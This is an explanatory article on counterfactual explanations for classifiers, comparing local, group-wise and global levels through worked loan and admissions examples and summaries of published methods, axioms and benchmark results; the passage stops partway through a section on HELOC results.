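# Local, group-wise and global counterfactual explanations compared

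## Counterfactual explanations and the three levels at which they are given

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to a person's data that would make a classifier decide differently about that person. A classifier is a program, usually fitted to past cases by machine learning, that sorts people or things into classes. A lender's classifier, for instance, uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to approve or refuse the application. Researchers produce counterfactual explanations at three levels. A local explanation covers one person, a group-wise explanation covers a subgroup whose members have something in common, and a global explanation covers everyone the classifier refuses.

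Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Their standard example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A modern classifier can contain millions of interacting variables, and a layperson can do little with a description of them but can understand the statement about income without it.

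### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Suppose a lender's classifier approves an application when yearly income, minus three times outstanding debt, is at least £27,000. The combinations of income and debt that give exactly £27,000 form the decision boundary, the line between approvals and refusals. Ruth earns £30,000 and owes £6,000. Her score is £12,000, which is £15,000 short, so the lender refuses her. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had owed £1,000 instead of £6,000. Another is that she would have got it with an income of £45,000, so a method for producing explanations needs some way to choose between them.

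Wachter and colleagues choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data. Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the classifier's weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data, looking for the altered record x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ruth's real record, f(x′) is the classifier's output on the altered record x′, and y′ is the output she wants, a score of £27,000. The squared term is the classification loss, which is zero when the output equals the target and grows with the gap between them. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records, and the weight λ sets how much the loss counts relative to that distance. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. For Ruth, counting in thousands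 of pounds and using the distance described next, λ = 0.01 gives a repayment of about £3,150, which is too little. The repayment is about £4,810 at λ = 0.1 and about £4,980 at λ = 1, and it approaches £5,000 as λ grows.

They suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median) and adding up the results. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. If the typical gap is £6,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, repaying £5,000 has a distance of 5/3, or about 1.67, while earning £15,000 more has a distance of 15/6, or 2.5. Ruth therefore receives the sentence about debt. This distance also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

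A poor choice of distance can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two actual values, the counterfactual for one student changed the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 but the exam score only from 48 to 45.9. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

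A grade average of −1.6 produces the requested output, but nobody has such an average. It lacks plausibility, the degree to which a counterfactual resembles real people in the data. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024) restate the objective as distance plus λ times any suitable classification loss. To secure plausibility, they also adopt the condition that the altered record must have at least a certain probability density among people who get the desired decision. They set that threshold at the first quartile of the densities in their training data, so about a quarter of real records fall below it.

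### Actions, costs and recourse

"Repay £5,000" is an action, a specified set of feature changes. Its cost is a number that measures how hard it is to carry out. This is often the distance, which is 1.67 in Ruth's case, but *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) bases cost on how far a change moves someone through the percentiles of the population. The action is valid for Ruth because it changes her decision. Repaying £3,000 would have a lower cost, but it is invalid because it would raise her score only to £21,000.

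An action offered to several people has to be judged by more than its validity for one of them. In *GLANCE*, Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues call the people who receive the classifier's unfavourable decision the affected population. They define effectiveness as the share of this population whose decision at least one of the offered actions would change. Each person's recourse cost is the cost of the lowest-cost offered action that works for them, so the average cost covers only the people for whom some action works. A set of actions can therefore have a low average cost because it fails everyone whose recourse cost would be high, and the average means little unless effectiveness is reported with it.

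Recourse is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one by changing features they can change. Ruth can repay debt, but she can't change her age, and some features can change in only one direction (people can gain a doctorate but not lose one). If only a change in age would reverse a refusal, the applicant has a counterfactual but no recourse. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as Ruth's lender does, the method of Ustun and colleagues searches only among changes the person could make. If it finds none, that proves the person has no recourse under the limits set for the features. Otherwise it can list several options, which they call a flipset. In their example, a person refused credit could go from five credit cards to three, or cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000.

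Even a counterfactual that alters only changeable features does not fully tell a person what to do. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between asking what profile would have got the loan and asking what actions would have led to that profile. The first question can be answered with the classifier alone, but the second also requires knowing how features affect one another in the world. If Ruth changes jobs to earn more, her time with her current employer drops to zero, and a lender may count that against her.

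### One refusal explained at three levels

The same lender also rejected three other applicants. Peter has debts, like Ruth, while Carol and David have low incomes and no debt. The table gives the smallest single change that works for each applicant alone, for each pair, and for all four.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Local | Group-wise | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | £30,000 | £6,000 | Repay £5,000 | Repay £5,000 | Earn £15,000 more |
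| Peter | £33,000 | £6,000 | Repay £4,000 | Repay £5,000 | Earn £15,000 more |
| Carol | £21,000 | £0 | Earn £6,000 more | Earn £9,000 more | Earn £15,000 more |
| David | £18,000 | £0 | Earn £9,000 more | Earn £9,000 more | Earn £15,000 more |

Carol and David have nothing to repay, so a single action for everyone has to raise income, and by enough to get Ruth approved, who is furthest from approval. All three columns have an effectiveness of 100%. The average cost is about 1.38 for the local actions, 1.58 for the group-wise ones and 2.5 for the global one. Telling everyone to earn £9,000 more instead would lower the average cost to 1.5, but it would work only for Carol and David.

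Some global methods allow the amount of change to vary. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) fixes the direction of change and lets each person move along it as far as they need. Kavouras and colleagues allow a small set of actions instead of one, with a maximum of four in their experiments.

Real group-wise explanations have the same form but use more features. Furman and colleagues applied their method to a public dataset of 10,459 applications for home equity credit lines, using five financial indicators that applicants might change fairly quickly. They allowed only increases in the number of satisfactory credit accounts and only decreases in the share of revolving credit in use. Their method sorted the applicants into six groups of very different sizes. The main recommendation was more satisfactory accounts for some groups and less revolving debt for others.

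### Who reads the explanations

The person affected wants to know about one case. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help that person understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show what would bring a better result next time. European law supports at least part of this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after the operator used automated credit scoring. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that allowed them to understand and challenge the decision. They added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, and that simply handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

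People affected by decisions also ask many questions that counterfactuals don't answer. *Information That Matters* (2024) reports interviews in which people without AI expertise asked questions about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health, before deciding whether to adopt them. They asked about the data and about each system's context, use and specifications, and Ruth's sentence about debt would answer very few of these questions.

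An auditor or regulator needs to know how the classifier treats people in general. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, give the example of how recourse differs across racial subgroups, which cannot be learned from any one person's explanation. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the paper that introduced local counterfactual explanations, where they expect large-scale statistical analysis to be the best tool for uncovering systematic bias. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, similarly say that in finance, global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. But they use "global" for any account of a model's overall behaviour, so this doesn't show that a regulator would be satisfied with a single action for all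 refused applicants.

Auditors can also combine local explanations to describe a population. Ustun and colleagues compute the action that requires the least effort for every refused person in a sample, then examine how many people have recourse and how the effort required varies among them.

The developer has many of the same questions as the auditor, but can still change the classifier. Ustun and colleagues point out that a classifier may give everyone a way to gain approval at one cut-off score but leave some people without one at a stricter cut-off. People may also be left without one if the classifier uses a feature that nobody can change, or is deployed in a population unlike the one in the training data. The developer therefore wants to know which design choices remove recourse, preferably before the lender starts using the classifier. Rawal and Lakkaraju designed their summaries for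 people deciding whether a model is good enough to deploy.

### A published comparison of the levels

Furman and colleagues compare the three levels in an appendix to the current version of their paper, from May 2026. These are their ratings in full:

| Aspect | Local | Group-wise | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | High | Moderate | Low |
| Scalability | Low (instance-specific) | Moderate-high | High |
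| Fairness analysis | Limited | Strong | Weak |
| Actionability | High (per instance) | High (per group) | Low |
| Interpretability | Complex for stakeholders | Balanced | Abstract |
| Privacy concerns | Higher risk (individuals) | Minimal | Minimal |

The appendix does not define the six aspects, so the definitions here follow their usual meanings. Specificity is how closely an explanation fits the individual, and scalability is how practical it is to compute explanations for large numbers of people. Fairness analysis means detecting whether some groups find it harder to get approved than others. Actionability is whether people can do what the explanation proposes, and interpretability is whether readers can understand it. Privacy concerns the risk that an explanation reveals something about the people in the data.

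Furman and colleagues took these ratings from seven earlier works, including those by Wachter and colleagues and Karimi and colleagues, rather than measuring them. Their own experiments address other quantities, chiefly validity, distance and plausibility. Theoretical work is also limited. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) observe in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that the vast majority of research concerns local counterfactuals and that the trade-offs between local and global ones remain poorly understood. Each rating is best treated as a claim to be tested with proofs, experiments and user studies.

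At least one entry in the table looks doubtful, namely the "weak" for fairness analysis at the global level. Rawal and Lakkaraju report that participants in their user study detected bias very effectively using their summaries, and Ley and colleagues report user studies in which global explanations helped people identify bias in recourse. Furman and colleagues themselves class both methods as global. Part of the disagreement may be over labels, since Rawal and Lakkaraju's summaries cover the whole population but consist of separate rules for different subgroups, which is close to what the table counts as group-wise.

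## What separates a local, a group-wise and a global explanation

Researchers disagree on which methods belong to which level. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods in one benchmark and classifies ten as local, two as global and two as group-wise. It counts GLANCE as group-wise, although its creators, Kavouras and colleagues, call its actions global. *CEL* also runs GLANCE as a global method by allowing it only one group. Classifying such methods requires asking what people share (an action, a direction or something else) and how many share it.

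### One formula for all three levels

Furman and colleagues describe the three levels with one equation:

X′ = X₀ + M S D

X₀ is a table of real records, with one row for each of N refused people and one column for each feature. X′ is a table of the same shape that holds the altered records. The other three matrices determine the changes:

- D contains the base vectors, one per row. A base vector is a set of feature changes, such as "debt down by £1,000, income unchanged".
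- S is the selection matrix, with one row per person and one column per base vector. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the base vector that applies to that person, and zeros elsewhere.
- M has the people's magnitudes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A magnitude is the number that multiplies a person's base vector.

Furman and colleagues use K for both the magnitude matrix and the number of base vectors. Here, M is the matrix and G is the number of base vectors. Each magnitude is the exponential of a learned number, so it is always positive and nobody moves backwards along a base vector.

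The four applicants from the lender example need only two base vectors. Each vector gives the change in income, then the change in debt, in thousands of pounds. The first is (0, −1), which means repaying £1,000, and the second is (1, 0), which means earning £1,000 more.

| Applicant | Row of X₀ | Row of S | Magnitude | Row of X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (30, 6) | (1, 0) | 5 | (30, 1) |
| Peter | (33, 6) | (1, 0) | 4 | (33, 2) |
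| Carol | (21, 0) | (0, 1) | 6 | (27, 0) |
| David | (18, 0) | (0, 1) | 9 | (27, 0) |

Ruth's row of S selects the repayment vector, and her magnitude multiplies it by five. Adding the result to her real record leaves her with a debt of £1,000. All four altered records score exactly £27,000, the lender's threshold.

In local explanations, each person has their own base vector and every magnitude is 1. S and M then have no effect, so the equation reduces to X′ = X₀ + D, where each row of D is one person's change. The search also splits into N independent searches, one per person.

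A global explanation has one base vector, which everyone selects. If every magnitude is 1, everyone takes the same action, which for these applicants is to earn £15,000 more. If the magnitudes vary, everyone shares only a direction, as in *GLOBE-CE*. Ruth then has to earn £15,000 more, Peter £12,000, Carol £6,000 and David £9,000, and the average cost falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

Any number of base vectors between one and N gives group-wise explanations. The table above is an example, but its altered records are the same as those from the local explanations. Two fixed actions had an average cost of 1.58, and two directions with personal magnitudes reduce it to 1.38, the same as for the local explanations. The results match because each applicant's lowest-cost change involves only one feature. Still, the example shows that the number of base vectors does not determine how personal an explanation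 is, since the magnitudes can supply much of the detail.

### How the method learns the groups

An analyst could fill in S by hand. Furman and colleagues learn it together with D and M by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces a total penalty. The difficulty is that S contains only zeros and ones, and a small adjustment cannot turn one into the other. They therefore replace S with a matrix of probabilities P, which they compute from a matrix B of unrestricted numbers. Each row b of B contains one person's scores for the G base vectors, and a function called sparsemax converts it into the nearest list of probabilities:

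p = the list in Δ that minimises ‖p − b‖²

Here Δ is the set of all lists of G non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With two base vectors, sparsemax turns scores of 0.6 and 0.2 into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and scores of 1.2 and 0.1 into exactly 1 and 0. Softmax, the more common function for this purpose, turns the second pair into about 0.75 and 0.25 and never produces an exact zero. Sparsemax can therefore place a person entirely in one group while the underlying scores remain adjustable.

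Someone with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would receive a blend of two base vectors and belong to neither group. To discourage this, Furman and colleagues add a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread:

ℓₛ = −(1 / (N log G)) · Σₙ Σ₉ pₙ₉ log pₙ₉

The sum runs over every person n and every base vector g. The penalty is 0 if each person is entirely in one group and 1 if everyone is spread evenly over all the groups. The person with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 contributes 0.88 to the average.

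A second entropy penalty limits the number of groups. It uses the share p₉ of the whole population that has base vector g:

ℓₖ = −(1 / log G) · Σ₉ p₉ log p₉

Suppose the four applicants can each use one of four base vectors. This penalty is 1 if each applicant uses a different one, 0.5 if they form two pairs, and 0 if they all use the same one. A group of three and a group of one give 0.41, so for a given number of groups, the penalty is lower when their sizes are unequal.

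The full objective adds these weighted penalties to the distance, a validity loss and a penalty for implausible records. A smaller term discourages base vectors that point in nearly the same direction. On its own, the group-count penalty would put everyone in one group. The distance and validity terms counteract this, because a base vector shared by people who need different changes either requires larger changes than some of them need or fails to change their decisions.

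Furman and colleagues start with as many base vectors as people, as in the local case, and the group-count penalty leaves most of them unused. In one series of tests, turning on this penalty reduced the number of groups from about 327 to about 17. Other weightings with both penalties on gave between about 17 and 87 groups, and each of these weightings changed every decision. The number of groups therefore depends partly on weights the analyst chooses, so a finding that a population "has six groups" means little without those weights.

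### Other things that researchers call global

Rawal and Lakkaraju's global explanation is a two-level set of if-then rules. An outer rule picks out a subgroup, and the inner rules pair the current values of some features with the values that would bring approval. Kavouras and colleagues use a small menu of actions as the global explanation, and *GLOBE-CE* uses one or a few shared directions. For Amgoud and Cooper, a global explanation is a reason that holds for a whole class, meaning all cases that get the same decision.

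People can also share a destination, even if they need different actions to reach it. Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, compare choosing counterfactuals to deciding where to build facilities for a set of customers. In one of their models, everyone in the group has the same counterfactual record, which serves as a benchmark. The lender could tell all four applicants that it would approve someone who earns £33,000 and owes nothing. To match that record, Peter would have to repay £6,000, while David would have to earn £15,000 more.

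### What a reason for a whole class can and cannot do

Amgoud and Cooper compare types of explanation by means of axioms, properties that one might require of any method for producing counterfactuals. They call such a method an explainer. It takes a classifier and one case, and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of feature values. These are their nine axioms in plain words:

| Axiom | Requirement |
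|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case already has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every case with the same decision has. |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the values in the explanation, and nothing else, always changes the decision, whatever the new values are. |
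| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case does not have. |
| Strong validity | Every case that has the values in the explanation gets a different decision. |
| Weak validity | Giving the case these values, and leaving the rest alone, changes its decision. |

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

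| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Amgoud and Cooper call a counterfactual a necessary reason if it identifies a value of the case without which the decision would have been different. "If it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach" is a global necessary reason, because every beach trip happens in hot weather. The mountain and the cinema have no global necessary reason, since neither has a value common to all its cases.

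Other counterfactuals name values that would have led to a different decision, and these are sufficient reasons. "If it had been mild" is a global sufficient reason against the beach, because no mild day leads there. Local sufficient reasons can be much weaker. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema, but would have gone to the mountain if they had liked skiing. On a mild day, a friend who likes skiing still goes to the cinema, so liking skiing rules out the cinema on the freezing day but not in general.

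Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing explainers produce reasons of this weaker kind, which satisfy novelty and weak validity. Ruth's sentence about debt is one such reason. Owing £1,000 would have got Ruth the loan, but Carol owes nothing and the lender still refused her.

Equivalence is the axiom that suits global explanations, because it requires the same answer for everyone with the same decision. Two of the impossibility results in the paper concern it:

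- No explainer can satisfy success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility together.
- No explainer can satisfy success, non-triviality, equivalence and novelty together.

The mountain trips illustrate the result about feasibility. One takes place on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, and the other on a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing. Only "mild" and "climbing" can explain the first trip, and only "freezing" and "skiing" can explain the second. Since these explanations have no feature in common, any reason given for both trips is either empty or false of one of them.

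The result about novelty needs another example, because "hot" would be new to both mountain trips and would change both decisions. In the appendix to the longer version of their paper, Amgoud and Cooper use two yes/no features and a class of cases in which both features have the same value. One member has "no" for both features and another has "yes" for both, so every possible value already belongs to one of them and none is new to both. Changing the first feature to "yes" would alter the decision for the first member, but the other already has that value.

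Members of a class may have nothing in common, so no single reason can describe them all. They may also differ so much that whatever would be a change for one is already true of another. These problems don't arise in every class, as the beach example shows, but an explainer meant to give an answer for every classifier will sometimes run into them.

A shared explanation always exists if it may include values that some people already have. Any complete record with a different decision will do, since a person who matched it exactly would get that decision. For example, a hot day with a friend who likes climbing is a global sufficient reason against the mountain. The shared destination of Carrizosa and colleagues is the same idea. Each person still has to work out which of the values differ from their own. Peter, for example, already earns the £33,000 in the lender's benchmark, so that part would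 not be a change for him.

These theorems are about feature values, so they don't directly cover an action such as "earn £15,000 more", which would leave Ruth with an income of £45,000 and David with £33,000. Actions can conflict in the same way, though. Suppose a clinic's classifier clears patients for an operation only if they weigh between 60 and 100 kilograms. A 50-kilogram patient has to gain weight and a 110-kilogram patient has to lose it, so no single action or direction works for both. With positive magnitudes, the unified formula needs at least two base vectors for these patients.

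### Hard cases

A shared direction with personal magnitudes gives four applicants four different amounts to earn. *GLOBE-CE* treats this as one global explanation, on the grounds that people can interpret a range of magnitudes more easily than a range of directions. Kavouras and colleagues object that it may contain as many actions as there are people. Both points are correct, because the direction is global and the amounts are local. An auditor can study one direction while each applicant gets a personal instruction. The average cost of such an explanation will usually compare well with that of a fixed action, but stating the explanation takes an extra number per person.

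A magnitude has a different meaning when the feature is a category, such as housing. A category is often stored as a list of zeros with a single 1. *GLOBE-CE* adds the base vector, multiplied by the magnitude, to this list and takes the largest entry as the new category. Suppose the categories are renting, living with family and owning, in that order, and the base vector is (0, 0.4, 1). A renter starts at (1, 0, 0) and becomes an owner when the magnitude exceeds 1. Someone who lives with family starts at (0, 1, 0) and needs a magnitude above about 1.67. The paper proves that any such vector is equivalent to a sequence of if-then rules that share the same outcome ("if renting, then owning"), and that more of the rules take effect as the magnitude grows. The magnitude therefore determines which people change category, rather than how far each person moves.

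A menu of four actions from which people choose is harder to classify. The lender needs only two, "repay £5,000" and "earn £9,000 more". If each applicant takes the easiest action that works, Ruth and Peter repay, and Carol and David earn more, just as they did under the group-wise explanation. Kavouras and colleagues call such a menu implicit when each person chooses from all of it, and explicit when the method divides people by their features and assigns one action to each group. On the definitions used here, the implicit menu is global and the explicit one is a set of group-wise explanations, even if the actions are identical. An explicit explanation assigns Ruth the repayment, whereas she could not tell from the menu alone that earning £9,000 more would fail.

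In the unified formula, an explanation for a group of one is a local explanation. Rawal and Lakkaraju likewise prove that several local methods are special cases of their rule sets. But a group can also be defined by a description instead of a list of people. *ReasonX* (2026) notes that most work on group explanations treats a group as a set of individual records, and proposes describing cases by constraints such as "age at least 20". Suppose the lender's explanation for "applicants who earn less than £32,000 and owe more than £5,000" is to repay £5,000. Ruth is the only current applicant who fits, and the action works for her. It would fail for a new applicant who earned £28,000 and owed £8,000. The explanation is a claim about everyone who fits the description, so it is group-wise even while the group has one member.

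At the other extreme, the collection of all local explanations covers everyone the classifier refuses. Kavouras and colleagues don't count it as a global explanation because nobody could easily interpret it, so their definition requires a small set of actions. The definition sets no maximum size, so the exact boundary is a matter of convention. Choosing a few actions from the collection doesn't reliably produce a good global explanation. For example, "Earn £15,000 more" works for all four applicants but is not the best local action for any of them. Kavouras and colleagues make the same point with a diagram of two people, in which the easiest action that works for both is a compromise between their separate best actions.

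### Groups known in advance and groups discovered

An auditor who wants to compare women with men already knows the groups. In the lender example, Ruth and Carol form one group and Peter and David the other. The smallest single-feature change that works for both women is to earn £15,000 more, and for both men it is to earn £12,000 more. The average cost is 2.25, compared with 1.58 when people are grouped by the changes they need, because the women's and men's groups each combine someone in debt with someone on a low income.

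The higher-cost groups allow a comparison between the sexes, which the cheaper groups don't, because each of those contains one woman and one man. The £3,000 gap is still poor evidence that the lender treats women worse, because it depends entirely on the person in each group who is furthest from approval. With local explanations, the women's average cost is slightly lower than the men's, at 1.33 against 1.42.

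Several methods work with either kind of group. Rawal and Lakkaraju let the user specify features such as race or gender, or leave the method to find the subgroups. The tree-based version of GLANCE, by Kavouras and colleagues, lets the user choose the features that divide people. Carrizosa and colleagues' models let the analyst either fix in advance which people share a counterfactual or make the division part of the optimisation.

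Methods that discover groups also differ in how they define similarity. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) introduces an algorithm that gives a single explanation to cases with similar features and predictions. However, similar people can need different changes, and Kavouras and colleagues warn that grouping by features alone can leave a group with an action that is either hard to carry out or ineffective. The other version of GLANCE starts with many small clusters of similar people and finds several actions that work for the centre of each. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest sum of two distances, one between their centres and the other between their average actions. It can therefore merge clusters of rather different people if similar actions work for them.

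The members of a group and their shared explanation depend on each other. Moving Peter out of Ruth's group may change the best action for those who remain, and a new action may suit different people. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for feature importance, which scores how strongly each feature influences a decision. Its algorithm computes explanations using only the members of each group, regroups people according to the results, and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving. In the paper's example, a medical classifier uses age and family history, and age appears more important across all patients. Dividing the patients into three groups shows that both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young or middle-aged patients with a weaker one, and neither matters much for older patients.

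Furman and colleagues handle the same dependence by learning the groups and base vectors together. Members of a group need only share a direction of change, and in one illustration the method groups people with very different records. This makes the groups hard to describe to an outsider. The method also does not determine what to tell a fifth applicant, because S has rows only for the people in the data. The lender would have to run the search again or devise a rule for assigning newcomers. Rule sets and trees avoid this problem because anyone can check which description fits them.

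An auditor can also look for subgroups within a group. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's rule sets, the outer rule can specify women, and the method finds the inner rules from the data. For the lender's two women, Ruth would repay £5,000 under one inner rule and Carol would earn £6,000 more under another. With so few applicants, each inner rule covers one person, so the actions are the same as those in the local explanations.

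## How much precision is lost when people share one explanation

In the comparison table by Furman and colleagues, specificity is high for local explanations, moderate for group-wise ones and low for global ones. One way to test these ratings is to measure how much larger a change a shared explanation requires of a person than the smallest change that would work for them alone. The shared change can never be smaller, because any change that works for someone as part of a shared explanation would also work for them as a local one. The order of the ratings is therefore right in principle, provided that all the explanations have to meet the same conditions. How much precision is lost depends on the shape of the decision boundary and on whether people share an action or only a direction.

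### When the boundary is straight

Suppose a college admits applicants whose maths and language marks add up to at least 10. Amy has 8 in maths and 1 in language, and Ben has 4 and 2. The cost of an action is the total number of marks gained. Amy is one mark short and Ben is four short, so their local explanations cost 1 and 4, an average of 2.5.

A single action for both Amy and Ben has to add four marks, because anything less would not get Ben approved. Amy must then gain four marks when she needed only one, and the average increase rises to four marks. With a shared action, everyone must change as much as the person farthest from approval needs to. Furman and colleagues credit this observation to *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022), which uses a decision tree to divide people into groups and assign an action to each group.

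The problem can be severe in a large population. If 99 applicants are one mark short and one applicant is ten marks short, local explanations require an average increase of 1.09 marks, but a single action that works for everyone requires an increase of 10. A one-mark increase would be enough for the 99 but would fail the applicant who is worst off.

A shared direction avoids this problem. The college can tell everyone to improve in maths, and Amy then gains one mark and Ben four, exactly as under their local explanations. This works for any straight boundary if people can change every feature freely. *GLOBE-CE* includes a derivation for linear classifiers, with cost measured as a weighted straight-line distance. The lowest-cost change for a person is

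δ = −y₀ · C⁻²w / ‖C⁻¹w‖²

Here y₀ is the person's score, which is negative if the classifier refuses them. The vector w contains the feature weights, C is a diagonal matrix of the costs of changing each feature, and double bars denote the length of a vector. Only y₀ differs from person to person, and it affects only the size of the change, so everyone's best local change points in the same direction.

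The lender's boundary is also straight, but a shared direction raised the average cost for its four applicants from 1.38 to 1.75 because Carol and David have no debt to repay. Sharing a direction may therefore raise this cost even when the classifier is linear, if there are limits on what people can change.

### When the boundary has a corner

A second college admits anyone with at least 10 in either subject. Ella has 9 in maths and 1 in language, and Tom has 2 and 8. Ella's local explanation is that one more mark in maths would get her admitted, and Tom's is that two more in language would get him admitted.

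The best shared action is to gain one mark in maths and two in language, which costs each applicant 3. Half of the marks they gain between them are useless, because the language marks don't help Ella and the maths mark doesn't help Tom. A shared direction also makes both applicants gain marks that don't help them. Let p be the share of all marks gained that are in maths. Ella has to gain 1/p marks to get the one maths mark she needs, and Tom has to gain 2/(1 − p) to get his two language marks. Their total cost is smallest when p is about 0.41, or about 1.41 language marks for every maths mark. Ella's cost is then 2.41 and Tom's is 3.41.

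| Applicant | Admission rule | Local | Shared action | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Total of 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | Total of 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Average* | | *2.5* | *4* | *2.5* |
| Ella | 10 in either subject | 1 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Tom | 10 in either subject | 2 | 3 | 3.41 |
| *Average* | | *1.5* | *3* | *2.91* |

Personal magnitudes remove all of the loss at the first college and almost none of it at the second. They help when people need different amounts of the same thing, but Ella and Tom need different things. If Ella needed two maths marks instead of one, the magnitudes would not help at all, because the best shared action and the best shared direction would both cost 4.

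Sharing an explanation also loses more precision when people's needs vary more. Suppose there are ten subjects, and each of ten applicants could get in with two more marks in a different subject. A local explanation requires 2 extra marks, while any explanation shared by all ten requires an average of at least 20 per applicant. With five groups of two, the average can fall to 4, and with ten groups of one it can return to 2. A group-wise explanation can be as precise as a local one if each group contains people with the same need, so describing group-wise precision as "moderate" is accurate only for some groupings.

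Kavouras and colleagues point out that two local actions can take less effort in total than a shared direction that still gives two people different instructions. This is true of Ella and Tom.

Kavouras and colleagues also compare shared actions with shared directions on COMPAS, a public dataset about reoffending, using a classifier built from many decision trees. *GLOBE-CE*'s directions amounted to 67 actions, which let most people get a different decision by making small changes. When they kept only three of these actions, far fewer people could get a different decision, and the average change required was larger.

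Classifiers built from decision trees split people at thresholds, as the second college does, so their boundaries have many corners. The experiments in *GLOBE-CE* give some idea of how much this matters. On HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit applications, one direction worked for every refused applicant when the classifier was logistic regression, which is linear. Using three directions changed neither that result nor the average cost. With boosted trees on the same data, one direction worked for 58% of refused applicants and three worked for 80%. On COMPAS, also with boosted trees, the share rose from 78% to 91%, and the average cost fell from 1.8 to 1.4.

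Some of the variation in these results is noise. On a small German credit dataset, effectiveness fell from 95% to 83% when the number of directions rose to three. Extra directions cannot reduce effectiveness if the original one remains available, so the random search for directions must have found worse ones in that run.

### One method at all three levels

Furman and colleagues ran their method at each level on six datasets, with 178 to 10,459 records and 2 to 64 features each. Moons and Blobs are artificial and have two features each. Law contains law students' records, Wine contains chemical analyses, and Digits contains small images of handwritten digits. The classifier was a neural network with two layers of 256 units.

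The table gives averages over five splits of the data. Distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered records. It can be compared within a row but not between rows. Plausibility is the share of altered records that reach the required probability density among cases with the desired decision.

| Dataset | Distance, local | Distance, group-wise | Distance, global | Plausibility, local | Plausibility, group-wise | Plausibility, global |
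|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 100% | 78% | 92% |
| Digits | 11.4 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 100% | 36% | 72% |
| HELOC | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 100% | 7% | 46% |
| Law | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 100% | 74% | 79% |
| Moons | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 100% | 92% | 63% |
| Wine | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 100% | 72% | 95% |

Validity differed little between the levels. It was 100% in every case except global explanations on Moons, where it was 91%. Local explanations had the shortest distances on five of the six datasets and the highest plausibility on all six, which supports their rating of "high".

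The group-wise results don't always fall between the local and global ones. Group-wise explanations are less plausible than global explanations on every dataset except Moons. Sharing cannot explain this, because a global explanation is a group-wise one with a single group. On Wine, the group-wise method ended with one group in every run, yet its plausibility was 72%, against 95% for the global method. The difference must come from how the search was set up or how well it worked.

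Furman and colleagues also measured plausibility with an isolation forest, which scores how easily a record can be separated from the others, and got a different ranking. By this measure, group-wise explanations matched or beat global ones on every dataset except HELOC.

The appendix reports identical group-wise results for the neural network and logistic regression, down to the running times. Two different classifiers would be very unlikely to produce the same results, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The significance tests compare rival methods only within the same level, so they don't help measure how much precision is lost when people share an explanation.

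### Why the global explanations were closer on HELOC

The principle that sharing an explanation can't reduce a person's distance to their counterfactual holds only if the shared and individual explanations meet the same conditions. In the HELOC row, global explanations had a shorter average distance than local ones (0.36 compared with 0.47), but only 46% of the global counterfactuals reached the plausibility threshold, while all of the local ones did.

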